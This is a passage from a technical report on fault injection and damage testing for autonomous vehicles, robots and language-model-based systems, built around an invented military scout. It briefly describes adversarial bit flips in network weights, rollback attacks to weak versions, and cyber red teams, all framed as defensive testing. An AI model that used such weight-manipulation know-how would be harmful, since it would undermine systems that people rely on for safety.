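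Kayotee's way of classifying results is still useful. The team first ran each scenario without faults and recorded the normal range of every monitored value. If all the values stayed within range after an injection, the fault was masked. If the software crashed or froze, the error was at least detectable. If it kept running with an abnormal value, the team called this silent data corruption and checked whether the error reached the controls and whether the car became unsafe. Signs of danger included a stopping distance longer than the distance to a collision and a shift of more than half a metre from the lane centre. The simulation never ran exactly the same way twice, so the team also had to synchronise its parts to make faulty and healthy runs comparable.

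Nvidia's restrictions kept all the numbers out of the Kayotee paper, so it provides a method but no evidence about how robust the software was. Both tools also left open which faults to try first. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a tool that found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, after weeks of random injection had found none.

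### Injecting false perceptions

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into the information that passes from perception to control, and calls the resulting false perceptions hallucinations. A simulated car has to cross a one-way street while five other cars with right of way approach from its left. Its control software looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The team ran 8,695 crossings without hallucinations and 9,661 with the injection software switched on, using six types of hallucination.

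| Type of hallucination | What the control software receives | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real car is absent | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All cars in one sector are absent | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Cars appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | Information is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
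| Linear drift | Every car's distance is wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Across all types the odds of a collision were 3.09 times the baseline. Collisions remained rare, since the baseline odds were only about 0.01.

Effects varied widely around these averages within each type. A drift of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no drift to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while a delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference. Hiding or inventing the third car in the line made collisions less likely. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of their intersection. For the scout, the direction of a navigation drift may matter as much as its speed, since a westward drift might push the vehicle onto harmless ground instead of into the forbidden field.

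The second measure in the study, the smallest distance between the car and any other, is harder to interpret. It averaged 8.62 metres without injection and was 1.73 metres shorter under the setting for permanent hallucinations. But under that setting the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject anything, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent. Since the team ran each setting about equally often, only about 18 per cent of these runs contained a hallucination. Even if the distance had dropped to zero in every one of them, the average would have fallen by only

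$$0.182 \times 8.62 \approx 1.57 \text{ metres}.$$

Something other than the hallucinations must therefore have shortened the distance. The injection software itself may have changed the car's behaviour, for instance by slowing the control loop. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline when the probability of injection was 1 or 5 per cent.

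Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults became active. Testers should also add a sham condition, in which the injection software runs but changes nothing. Any difference between the sham and the ordinary baseline comes from the software itself. The size of the collision effects depends on this one intersection and on deliberately simple perception and control software, so none of the ratios apply to the scout.

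### When a stored file is wrong

A corrupted file can fail to load, fail an integrity check, or load normally and change what the vehicle does. An integrity check compares the file with a checksum or a digital signature, and a signature also shows who issued the file. Each outcome needs its own test because each depends on a different part of the software.

To test how the scout handles a file that fails to load, its team can cut off the end of a map file or remove it. The team should do this once before start-up and once for a single tile beyond the hilltop, so that the second failure comes in the middle of the mission. A good response would be to stop at the edge of the last readable tile, report the missing one and give up after a fixed number of attempts. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a system based on a language model that kept retrying after a tool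 returned a malformed reply, and ran up 2,400 dollars in charges over a weekend. Without a limit on attempts, a scout could use up its computing time on a broken file while still moving.

To test the integrity check, the team changes the contents of a file but keeps it readable and leaves the old checksum in place. The software should reject the file. The team should also load untouched files, since a check that rejects good files would ground healthy vehicles. In another run, the team should change the data in memory after the file has passed the check, because a check that runs only at loading will miss this change.

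Rejecting the file leaves the scout without a map, so it now has to decide what to use instead. The Department of Defense lists fallback options among the recovery mechanisms that testers should verify, but gives no procedure. For a return to an older version, the team could run four cases:

- The older map is intact and still accurate. The scout should load it, tell the patrol which version it is using and continue.
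- The older map is intact but out of date. If only the newest map marked the field as forbidden, the old one shows open ground. The scout should take the boundary from its orders or stop.
- The older file is intact but does not match the other files, for example because an old recogniser numbers its object types differently from the current route software. The scout should detect the mismatch before it moves.
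- The older file is also corrupt, or there is none. The scout should enter a safe state.

Mismatched versions are easy to overlook because each file passes its own check. In another of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new model for turning text into numbers, while the software that processed questions kept using the old model. Nothing crashed, but the average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained.

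An attacker may also want the scout to return to an older version with a known weakness. The team should check that the scout refuses versions its owners have withdrawn, and that it reports any return to an older file.

To test a corrupted file that still loads and changes behaviour, the team alters the contents and computes a new checksum so that the integrity check passes. This reproduces the effect of a file that was wrong when its maker issued it. The team then runs the same mission with the intact file and with the altered one, and looks for the first decision that differs. Suppose a configuration file gives the scout's width as 0.8 metres instead of 1.2. The two runs will match until the scout reaches a gap one metre wide, which it will try to drive through in the run with the false width. If the decisions never differ, the team can call the fault masked only if the log shows that the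 software used the altered value, because a run without narrow gaps would not test the effect of the false width.

### Bit errors in neural-network weights

A file of model weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, may hold millions of values, and nobody can tell by looking whether one is wrong. *AFarePart* (2025) lists memory corruption, transmission noise and deliberate manipulation as causes of weight errors. The simplest error is a flipped bit, a 0 that becomes a 1 or the reverse.

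The harm depends greatly on which bit flips. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. For a weight of 0.5, flipping the lowest digit bit changes the value by about 0.00000006. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which can far exceed every other number in the calculation. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which flips in high exponent bits caused disproportionately large errors in a network's output. Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent, so a single flip can shift a value by at most half its range.

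*RAPID-DNN* (2026) describes a typical random test. The software selects each stored number independently with a fixed probability, flips one bit in each selected number, runs the network, and repeats the trial with new random locations. If the scout's recogniser had ten million weights and the probability were one in a million, each trial would corrupt ten weights on average. The team would have to report the probability, the type of bit and the number of trials, because the result would be very hard to interpret without them.

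*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which an attacker who could flip bits in memory reduced accuracy by up to 99 per cent without knowing the model. This is a worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the damage from ageing memory or stray radiation. *AFarePart* reports that errors in the lowest bits are milder but more frequent, and that their effects add up.

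Networks also differ in how well they tolerate errors. In a comparison cited by *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), two widely used image networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, tolerated faults in their weights better than a third, VGG16. A test of one recogniser is therefore weak evidence of how well its replacement will tolerate faults, even if both are equally accurate without them. Other studies found that the early layers of image networks were more fragile than later ones, and that permanent faults caused more errors than temporary ones.

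Newer work has made such tests much faster. *TreeFI* (2026) takes the values of the weights into account when it selects faults. On ResNet8, a small image network, it needed 79,426 injections and an hour and a half, while two older methods needed 753,050 and 1,043,629 injections and took about 15 and 20 hours. On six layers of another small network, it still took almost 16 hours, compared with more than nine days for the slowest method. Even *TreeFI* needs far too many injections if each one requires a ten-minute drive. The scout's team should use it on the recogniser alone, then test only the most harmful errors in full missions.

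Those missions are necessary because the weight studies mostly measure how accurately a network classifies, not what a vehicle then does. A recogniser that misses a ditch in one frame may detect it in the next, or the lidar may detect it instead. In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues criticised earlier studies of single networks for ignoring how the rest of the software can compensate for such errors. A small loss of accuracy can also do more harm than its size suggests, because the added errors may all be missed ditches.

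A common defence is to store three copies of a neural network's most important weights and use the majority value, as in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025). Testers can check this defence by corrupting a bit in one copy, then the same bit in two copies. The defence should fail in the second test, and also when the file was already corrupted before the software copied it.

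### Faults in a system built on a language model

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents, including the ones with the retry loop and the document index. Of these, 97 came from public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. All involved systems with at least two interacting AI components. In 51 per cent, the system kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong. These silent failures went undetected for 4.2 days on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

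The researchers sorted the incidents into 23 types of failure and built a test system to reproduce one example of each. The system had six components: a router for incoming questions, a document retriever, a reranker that reorders the results, a language model, a module that operates four external tools, and an orchestrator that coordinates the rest. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each of several protective measures. They recorded how many components a failure reached, how long detection and recovery took, and what share of simultaneous requests it affected.

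A circuit breaker cuts off a component after repeated errors and sends the others a prepared substitute. It reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. Separate memory and usage limits for each component reduced the share of affected requests from 78 to 28 per cent. Quality checks between components caught 73 per cent of silent failures. Systems with at least three protective measures recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, while those with only basic monitoring took 28.7 minutes.

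These figures probably overstate how well the measures work. The faults came from the same list of failures that the measures were meant to address, and the comparison system lacked even the ordinary retries that many companies use, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge. They also tested only one system, which answered questions rather than moving through terrain. The quality checks added a median of 120 milliseconds per request, which hardly matters for a written answer, but a scout moving at five metres a second would travel 60 centimetres in that time.

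Paul and Nandy's circuit breaker has to monitor the quality of the content as well as error codes, because most AI failures return a success code. This design point also applies to vehicles, since a circuit breaker that counted only error messages would never cut off the scout's drifting receiver.

### Failure path testing

Each test so far has started with one fault, but the harm often comes several steps later. The Department of Defense recommends failure path testing, which looks for sequences of events that could lead to an error or an undesired outcome. Testers create conditions such as invalid input, a slow or broken network, a crash, a shortage of memory, a lost database connection, or two programs changing the same data at once. They check that the software reports the error clearly, logs it, recovers by retrying or switching to a fallback, and loses functions gradually rather than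 all at once.

For the scout, one sequence of events could begin with a damaged map tile. The integrity check rejects the tile, the software loads last month's map, that map doesn't show the forbidden field, and the route software plans a shortcut across the field. Every step except the last looks like a success, so a test that ended once the fallback map loaded would miss the problem. The team should run the whole sequence, and also start runs at the later steps, for example with last month's map already loaded. Otherwise an early check that happens to work may hide a later fault.

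The department advises testers to automate these tests, repeat them after every code change, record the steps that reproduce each failure, and review past failures for patterns. It also warns that complex systems have too many paths to map, and that the tests may need special equipment, raise false alarms, or miss failures that take time to appear. On a live vehicle, a runtime-assurance monitor makes such tests safer because it can take control when the main software misbehaves, but the log must show every time the monitor takes control.

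The department's list of checks also has a gap. It covers error messages, retries and fallbacks, but a silent fault triggers none of these because the software doesn't detect that anything is wrong. When a failure path starts with a drifting receiver, testers therefore first need to establish whether anything in the vehicle could have detected the drift and whether it did.

### What a live cyber team adds

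None of these tests requires anyone to break into the vehicle. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2022), from the United States Navy's operational test force, describes cyber threats by whether they destroy, corrupt, deny or expose data. Testers can reproduce most of these effects directly. They can choose exactly when an injected effect starts and how large it is, then repeat it exactly, whereas a real attack may work one day and fail the next. An injected effect also remains useful for testing after engineers fix a particular vulnerability, because another attack may have the same effect.

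In *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Siil (2021) takes this approach to its limit by assuming that an attacker has complete control of a submarine's autonomy software. He examines only what would then protect the passengers and the mission. He simulates a fictitious tourist submarine, since simulation costs far less than testing real vessels and puts nobody at risk. Because he assumes the attacker is already in control, he doesn't need to show that a given attack is possible, but his results also cannot show how likely such a takeover is.

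A live team can show whether an attacker could reach the subsystem. The DOT&E (2014) procedures described a cooperative assessment in which specialists search openly for weaknesses through documents, inspections, interviews and automated scans. Under DOT&E (2018), operational testers were to follow this with an adversarial assessment, and together the two were to identify vulnerabilities, examine attack paths, evaluate the defences and establish the effects on the mission. The attackers may be a cyber red team. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, a Department of Defense instruction defines such a team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities against a targeted mission.

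A live team can also adapt to the scout's responses, unlike an injection tool that replays a fixed drift. The team may find combinations that aren't on the list, such as a single weakness that exposes both the radio and the map store.

A live team's failure to get in is much weaker evidence than its success, because an opponent with two years might succeed where the team failed in two weeks. The scout's team should keep an injected fault on its list even if the live team could not cause it, and note that no one has yet shown how an attacker could. When the live team succeeds, the testers should record the effect on the vehicle's data and add it to their injection tool. They can then reproduce that effect in a hundred runs, even if the live team achieved it only once.

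### Checking that the fault is realistic

Injected faults can easily be simpler than real ones. Paul and Nandy cite a survey of 160 papers on failures and fault injection that found discrepancies between simulated and real failures. Nascimento and colleagues linked each hallucination in their study to a component fault that could plausibly cause it. This is a sensible start, but it does not show that the injected version matches the real one in size, timing or side effects.

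The better check is to produce a few real faults and compare them with the injected ones. The scout's team could let the main computer overheat in a test chamber and record how late each message arrives. It should compare the average, spread and pattern over time of the real and injected delays, because a steady delay of half a second is easier to handle than bursts of three seconds. It should also check what else changed. Real overheating slows every module, so a tool that delays only the camera leaves the lidar data on time and makes the problem easier to detect. Finally, the team can replay both recordings to the same route software. If the decisions differ, the injected fault is not a good enough substitute, even if the delays look similar.

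The level at which a tool injects errors can also distort the result. Kayotee put bit errors straight into values that the processor was about to use, so it left out the many physical faults that hardware absorbs before they reach such values. Its results would overstate the harm done by an average physical fault. The team planned to expose processors to a particle beam and compare the real errors with the injected ones. Kayotee also left out memory errors because the team assumed that error-correcting circuits would repair them, so its results would not apply to a cheaper computer without such circuits.

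Tests of model weights should use the number format and chip that the vehicle will use. *AFarePart* injects faults after converting the weights to integers, because many of the target chips compute with integers. A test on the original floating-point weights would include exponent errors that cannot occur on such a chip. Results from a prototype may also not transfer to the final chip. According to the work on the Intel device, fault rates measured on reprogrammable chips do not directly apply to finished ones.

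Attackers choose the size and timing of their attacks, so there are no typical values to match. For the drifting receiver, the team can instead test a range of drift speeds, from too slow to matter to so fast that any plausibility check would reject the drift, and report where the scout begins to fail. It should label each speed as observed in a real fault, achieved by the live team, or assumed.

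## Reproducing battle damage

The invented scout's team can restore a corrupted map file in a minute and repeat the test a hundred times. But if the team fires at the vehicle, it may need a new one for the second run. The second shot will also do different damage, because two shells of the same type scatter their fragments differently. A single hit can also affect several subsystems through the parts they share. A cut power cable stops every part it feeds, a bent frame misaligns every sensor bolted to it, and a leaking coolant pipe leaves the computer working normally for some minutes before it overheats.

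Target vehicles have long been scarce. GAO found that a lack of targets had hampered both the armour and the aircraft tests in the American joint live-fire programme of the 1980s. Testers therefore do most of their runs with cheaper substitutes, and fire at vehicles only when they need to learn something they cannot learn from the substitutes.

### Computing and simulating the damage

The cheapest method is a vulnerability model, a program that calculates what a given weapon would break. Nelson and Bely (2006), in *Cost-Effective Live-Fire Test and Evaluation Strategies*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describe the calculation in four levels. Level 1 is the meeting of weapon and vehicle, level 2 the state of each component afterwards, level 3 the capabilities the vehicle has left, and level 4 its remaining use for the mission. The result at level 2 is a damage state, which is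 a list with one entry per component:

$$d = (d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n), \qquad d_i = 1 \text{ if component } i \text{ still works, and } 0 \text{ if not.}$$

A second calculation turns this list into capabilities, which analysts compare with what each mission task needs. They usually write those needs as a logical condition. The condition for the scout to reach the hilltop might be "a working computer, at least one drive motor, and either the camera or the lidar".

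Suppose the team simulates 1,000 shell bursts to the left of the scout. The scout loses its lidar in 100 of them and its rear drive motor in 80. If the two losses were independent, it would lose both in about 8 bursts, but in the simulation it loses both in 30, because a burst that throws many fragments at the left side tends to hit several things there. The team had left this pair off its list of 131 states because the lidar and the drive train share no location or power supply. It now adds the pair, since it had overlooked shell bursts as a shared cause.

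The model predicts damage but does not represent decisions. Testers can use it to choose which damage states to present to the software, and for that they need the separate outcomes. Nelson and Bely recall that older models gave only an expected value, which people often misread as the most likely result, while newer ones give a distribution. The model's yes-or-no entries are a more serious limitation. A camera on a bent mount has to count as either working or dead, so the model leaves out silent faults.

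The next step is to load each damage state into a simulator and let the decision software run the mission. Thousands of runs can show how its choices change with the damage, the terrain and the moment of the hit. But the simulation misses whatever its model of the vehicle leaves out. For example, with the rear motor dead, the scout's front wheels might spin on a steep bank that the simulator lets it climb. Some military simulators are also too coarse to test decisions about partial damage. According to Nelson and Bely, the ones that analysts relied on to judge how damage affects a battle typically treated a vehicle as either fully functional or killed, and seldom as partly working.

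### Disabling, breaking and shooting real vehicles

On a real vehicle, the mildest method is to disconnect a part or switch it off. The scout's team can fit remote switches to the lidar and the rear motor and trigger them at the same point on the track in every run. The software then has to make decisions with real sensor noise, real mud and the handling of a half-powered vehicle. The switches should bypass the scout's own computer, or the software might receive a shutdown message that it would not get if a shell had hit the part.

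Unplugging a part doesn't reproduce the side effects of real damage. An unplugged lidar just stops sending data, whereas a torn cable may touch the frame, pull down the supply voltage and restart the computer. Controlled damage is more realistic because testers physically break a chosen part, for example by cutting a cable, draining the coolant or bending a mount. They still know what they broke and when, so they can link a change in behaviour to its cause. However, they can only test damage they have thought of, and each run uses up parts.

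Nelson and Bely note that live fire sometimes reveals a damage mechanism nobody had anticipated, and that testers cannot study cascading damage properly until they have complete, realistic vehicles. In live-fire tests, powerful weapons also often did much less harm to a vehicle's fighting ability than analysts had expected, so a damaged machine that still partly works is a common result and worth testing.

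Traditional live-fire tests reveal little about decisions, though. After the shot, testers took the vehicle to a workshop or test track, drove it, fired its guns and tried its radio at fixed distances. Nelson and Bely object that this measures lost capability but rarely shows whether the loss matters to a mission or whether somebody could work around it. They proposed sending damaged vehicles on a realistic task alongside undamaged ones. The scout's software has to find the workarounds that a crew would look for in their armoured vehicles.

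Testers can fire shells at an uncrewed scout while it drives towards the hilltop with its software running and its logs recording, which they could not do with a crew aboard. Each shell burst gives only one damage state and one response, so the team should reproduce the damage for repeat runs, as it would the effect of a successful cyberattack, but using switches and cut cables.

The Department of Defense requires live-fire tests on a complete, combat-loaded system unless the secretary grants a waiver because testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. A programme with a waiver must combine tests of parts and systems with accredited simulations and, where appropriate, combat data. This alternative is weaker for decisions than for armour, because plates and pumps can be tested separately but the scout's choice depends on the combination of everything that broke.

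### What Manual 5000.99 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its detailed rules in *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (DoD Manual 5000.99, 2024). Testers must establish how easily an enemy can find and hit a system, what a hit does to it, how well it recovers during or after the mission and, if applicable, how many users are hurt. They must do this for each relevant threat, whether physical, cyber, electromagnetic, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and also for coordinated attacks.

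Testing starts with components and works up to the complete system and the systems around it. It includes controlled damage and must look for second- and third-order effects, such as a computer failing because its cooling failed. Programme managers must provide test articles for destructive tests of critical assets. Test plans should describe where components sit, how well the backups are separated, and which functions would suffer if a part failed.

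The reporting rules matter most for people testing decisions. Reports must give mission or capability performance during and after the attack. For each response, they must record who or what responded, what prompted it, how long it took, how it turned out, whether it was appropriate, and whether it itself caused any harm. They must also state whether the attack damaged the backup systems.

The manual comes closest to judging a decision when it uses the word "appropriate", but it gives no standard for what is appropriate. It treats AI mostly as a threat or as something to attack. When a live cyberattack would be too expensive or impractical, the manual lets testers use a "white card", an event they declare instead of carrying it out. This shortcut fails for autonomous systems. Testers can tell a human crew that the lidar is dead, and the crew can act on that, but the scout's software will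 keep using the lidar until the data stop.

### Aircraft and robots that kept moving

The best-known damage experiment with an autonomous aircraft used a small jet-powered model of the F/A-18 fighter. Rockwell Collins flew it for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft* (Gavrilets, 2008) describes the flights. In April 2007 the aircraft took off by itself, climbed, ejected its right aileron (the hinged surface that controls roll) and landed by itself. In two more flights a year later, it ejected parts of the right wing amounting to 41 and 60 per cent of the wing's area moment.

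Area moment counts a piece of wing for more the further out it is. If it means area multiplied by distance from the root, then on a plain rectangular wing the loss of 60 per cent leaves a fraction $x$ of the span, where

$$x^2 = 0.4, \qquad x \approx 0.63,$$

so the missing area is only about 37 per cent. DARPA (2008) described the same flight as the loss of most of the wing, which probably exaggerates.

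One program used the attitude of the whole aircraft to replace the lost roll control and was designed to restore control in about a second. A second program worked alongside it, comparing the aircraft's behaviour with what it should have been and adjusting the autopilot over about a minute. With 60 per cent of the area moment gone, the second program cut the typical roll error from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees, and the aircraft landed with a height error under a foot.

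The team also briefly switched off the first program on the damaged aircraft. The aircraft rolled to 90 degrees and lost height, then flew on and landed after the program was restored. The comparison is strong because the damage was the same with the program on and off. Three successful landings are much weaker evidence about reliability. In the company's simulations, which varied wind and turbulence, the aircraft survived every run at 20 per cent damage but only 90 per cent of runs at 30 per cent damage. Gavrilets does not define the damage percentages, so they may not be comparable with the flights.

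*UAVs in damage tolerance flight tests from Rockwell Collins* (McHale, 2010) reported more flights with heavier damage. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft flew once with 80 per cent of its right wing removed and once with 60 per cent removed along with parts of the tail, and it also landed after its engine was turned off. Rockwell Collins then planned to move the software to an operational drone. All these results come from the company and its sponsor.

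The flights tested control, meaning the ability to stay in the air and follow a path. Gavrilets lists an "emergency mission management system" among the key technologies, but names only the two control programs as demonstrated. The flights did not test whether a drone with a third of one wing missing should continue to its target, divert or go home.

NASA's work on a full-size F-15 had the same limit for a simpler reason, since a pilot was on board. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which software imitated a frozen stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces. Pilots flew in formation with and without a neural network that adapted the controls. With the network on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but the pilots tended to set off rolling oscillations. A test that counted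 only safe landings would have missed that the network made roll harder to control.

A legged robot came somewhat closer to making decisions. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (*Nature*, 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues first used a simulation of an intact six-legged robot to store about 13,000 ways of walking, each with a predicted speed. They then damaged the robot's legs in five ways, including removing some of them. The robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, revised its predictions for similar gaits and tried again until it found one that was good enough. This usually took less than two minutes, and the robot did not need to identify the damage.

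The robot made good decisions about which gait to try next, but its goal was fixed, and it never had to judge whether it was wise to keep walking. Trying out gaits also carries a risk that didn't show up in the laboratory, because two minutes of stumbling is harmless on a flat floor but could be fatal beside a minefield.

### When a group loses members

If an enemy shoots down three of ten drones, the group may be badly damaged even if the other seven are in perfect condition. Which three are lost matters as much as the number, because one of them may have been relaying messages for the rest. In *Resilient UAV Swarm Communications With Graph Convolutional Neural Network*, Mou, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated drone groups that suddenly lost members and split into parts that could not communicate. They used a neural network to plan where the remaining drones should fly to reconnect, which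 restored the links faster than existing methods.

This tests a real decision, where each survivor should go, but only in simulation and only for reconnecting the group, which can conflict with the mission. Suppose ten scouts each watch one stretch of road and three are lost. If the other seven bunch together to restore their radio links, they may leave half the road unwatched. Testers should record how much of the task the group still does, as well as whether its members can communicate, and compare losing random members with losing the most useful ones. They should also include cases where so few members remain that the right decision is to withdraw.

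### A hit on the scout

Losing the lidar and the rear motor makes a good test because the two losses require different changes. The scout has one motor on each axle, so it keeps its steering and half its power. When the shell bursts at 09:40, the hilltop is 1,200 metres away and the patrol needs the road watched from 09:55. Undamaged, the scout would climb at 2 metres a second and arrive at 09:50. On one motor it climbs at 1 metre a second and would arrive at 10:00, five minutes too late. A nearer ridge, 600 metres away, has a slightly worse view, but the scout can reach it by 09:50.

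The missing lidar limits how fast the scout can safely go. Suppose that with only the camera, it recognises a ditch from 3 metres away, takes a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v + v^2/2$, which is 4 metres at full speed. It has to stay below about 1.6 metres a second to stop in time.

| Decision (invented scout) | What should change | Observation that shows it |
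|---|---|---|
| Which sensors to trust | The software stops using lidar distances and treats ground the camera cannot judge as blocked | The log shows no old lidar data in use, and the scout avoids a shaded ditch |
| How fast to drive | The limit falls to 1.6 metres a second | The scout keeps to the limit on level ground, where one motor could still exceed it |
| Which way to go | The route avoids banks too steep for one motor | The new route is in the log before the wheels start to slip |
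| Where to go | The nearer ridge replaces the hilltop | The log shows both arrival times, calculated at half power |
| Whether to return | The scout sets a new point for turning back | The log shows an energy estimate for the trip home on one motor |
| What to report | The patrol learns of the damage and the new plan | The patrol receives the message and can repeat its content |

Some of these observations help distinguish a scout's decisions from its physical limits. A lower speed on level ground shows that the scout chose to slow down, whereas on the climb it may slow down only because it lacks power.

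The team should run the mission with the scout undamaged, with each loss alone, and with both. With only the lidar gone, the scout can still reach the hilltop by about 09:53, so it should slow down and keep its destination. With only the motor gone, it should change its destination and keep its normal speed limit. If it heads for the ridge in both cases, it is probably applying the same rule to any damage. The team can also check the scout's decisions by moving the hit. If the shell bursts 200 metres below the hilltop at 09:40, even a scout with both losses can arrive before 09:44, so it should carry on.

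## Separating bad decisions from lost capability

A damaged machine that fails its mission may have had no way to succeed, or it may have missed a good option. The mission score falls in both cases. Suppose the invented scout's score falls from 0.90 to 0.54 when its navigation goes wrong without raising an alert. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the scout needs a better receiver or better route software.

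Sparrow and colleagues want testers to ask whether good performance was possible in the given environment. Their example is a Doppler radar, which finds objects by their movement. If it misses a fast vehicle, it has a fault that engineers can fix, because fast vehicles stand out. It can catch more slow vehicles only by raising more false alarms. A parked vehicle may look exactly like its background, and there may be no radar of that size and power that could find it. Radar engineers know in advance which of these problems are hard. Many autonomous systems have no theory that predicts this, so testers have to find out by experiment what a damaged machine could still have done.

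### A reference that faces the same damage

The experiment is to run the same missions with a reference decision-maker in charge. This is a planner or a human expert that controls the same degraded machine, on the same terrain and with the same deadline. The decision shortfall is the reference's mission score minus the system's. Let $R$ be the reference's score, $S$ the system's score and $D = R - S$ the shortfall, with a subscript 0 for the intact machine and 1 for the degraded one. Then

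$$S_0 - S_1 = (R_0 - R_1) + (D_1 - D_0).$$

In words, the total drop equals the fall in the reference's score plus the growth in the decision shortfall.

| Mission score (invented scout) | Intact | Navigation silently wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference decision-maker | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| Scout's own software | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Decision shortfall | 0.05 | 0.21 | +0.16 |

Lost capability accounts for 0.20 of the 0.36 drop. Even the reference, which steers by camera and map when the position is known to be unreliable, drives more slowly and sometimes has to give up where there are no landmarks. The other 0.16 is added shortfall, which better decisions could have avoided. All four scores are estimates, so the team should report them with confidence intervals.

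Without the intact runs, the team would blame the fault for the whole shortfall of 0.21, although 0.05 of it was there before. The healthy baseline can account for a much larger share of the failures. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes an experiment that injected faults into an AI planner for robots on the Moon. Under one of the rules for when the robot may act, hazardous actions occurred in 7.4 to 8.3 per cent of trials at every fault rate. Of the 333 hazardous actions that followed faulty planner calls, 325 came from plans that would have skipped a sensor check before an irreversible step even without the fault. A tester who looked only at the change would correctly call this rule robust to planner faults, but would miss the hazardous actions that the planner causes even when it is not faulty.

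Differences between scores also shrink as the damage worsens. If the reference can succeed in only 10 of 100 runs, the shortfall cannot exceed 0.10, even for software that fails every time. For severe damage, the team should therefore also report the system's score as a share of the reference's. The scout's share falls from 95 per cent when it is intact to 72 per cent with the drift.

The reference in the table has an advantage over the scout's software, because it knows about the fault. To find out how much this knowledge is worth, the team runs an uninformed reference, which is the same planner with only the signals that the scout's software receives. It scores 0.66, which splits the shortfall in two:

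$$0.75 - 0.54 = (0.75 - 0.66) + (0.66 - 0.54) = 0.09 + 0.12.$$

The 0.09 comes from missing information, and another sensor or a warning from the patrol might recover it. The 0.12 comes from poor choices, such as ignoring an inertial sensor that disagrees with the receiver, and only better software would recover it. Part of the 0.12 probably comes from the same mediocre driving that caused the 0.05 loss in the healthy runs.

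### How to build the reference

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any reference. But the split separates bad decisions from lost capability only if the reference is close to the best that the damaged machine could do.

A related measure in reinforcement learning is regret, the loss a policy accumulates compared with an optimal one. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026), which deals with AI agents that use software tools, distinguishes regret analyses from its own problem, where faults arise while the agent is working. The scout's fault also begins partway through the mission. A reference that had driven from the start might be in a better place when the fault struck, so the team should start the reference and the software from the same saved moment.

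The reference also needs the same options as the system, and the team has to count losses in the same way for both. *AquaMend* (2026), a study of robots that have acted on false beliefs and must decide what to undo, explains why. A decision-maker that knows the true state and always chooses optimally could copy whatever the ordinary system does, so on average it cannot do worse. The argument does not cover a reference that follows a fixed rule. One all-knowing reference in the study corrected every real failure, although leaving the failure alone would sometimes have led to a smaller loss. A reference for the scout that followed the fixed rule "return to base whenever the position is unreliable" would score zero under the drift, however much it knew about the fault.

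A shortfall of minus 0.54 would immediately show that the reference is flawed. A mediocre reference is more dangerous because its results look reasonable. Suppose the reference scores 0.95 on the intact scout but only 0.60 under the drift, because it reads camera images badly. The shortfall under the drift is then 0.06, and the drop of 0.36 splits into 0.35 of lost capability and 0.01 of added shortfall. The software's decisions appear to cause almost none of the drop, so the programme buys a receiver it may not need.

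Giving the reference too much information causes the opposite error. If the team gives it the scout's true position, the team has in effect repaired the receiver. The same happens if the team tells it that the drift is exactly one metre east every ten seconds, because it can subtract the error. It would score 0.95 again, and the whole drop of 0.36 would look like bad decisions. The team should tell the informed reference when the position became unreliable and how far off it could be, but not the actual error. A similar problem arises when the degraded subsystem is the main computer. The damage doesn't affect a planner that runs on a fast server, so the team has to limit the planner to the computing time that the scout has left.

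In simulation, the reference can be a planner that tries out hundreds of routes before each decision. In the field, it can be an expert who drives by remote control and sees only the scout's degraded data. People are poor at reading raw laser distances, so an expert may be a weak reference when the camera has failed.

With several references, the team can use the one with the best average result under a given degradation. It should not pick the best result in each run, because that rewards luck. If two references each succeed in 75 per cent of runs, independently of each other, at least one succeeds in about 94 per cent of runs, but no single decision-maker could achieve that rate.

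If no usable reference exists, experts can judge the decisions directly, examining the reasons for them as well as the results. Porter and colleagues also recommend measuring progress along the way, as yards gained help to judge a single play in American football. For the scout, these measures could be its true distance from the track and the minutes to spare at each bend.

### Lost reward and changed decisions

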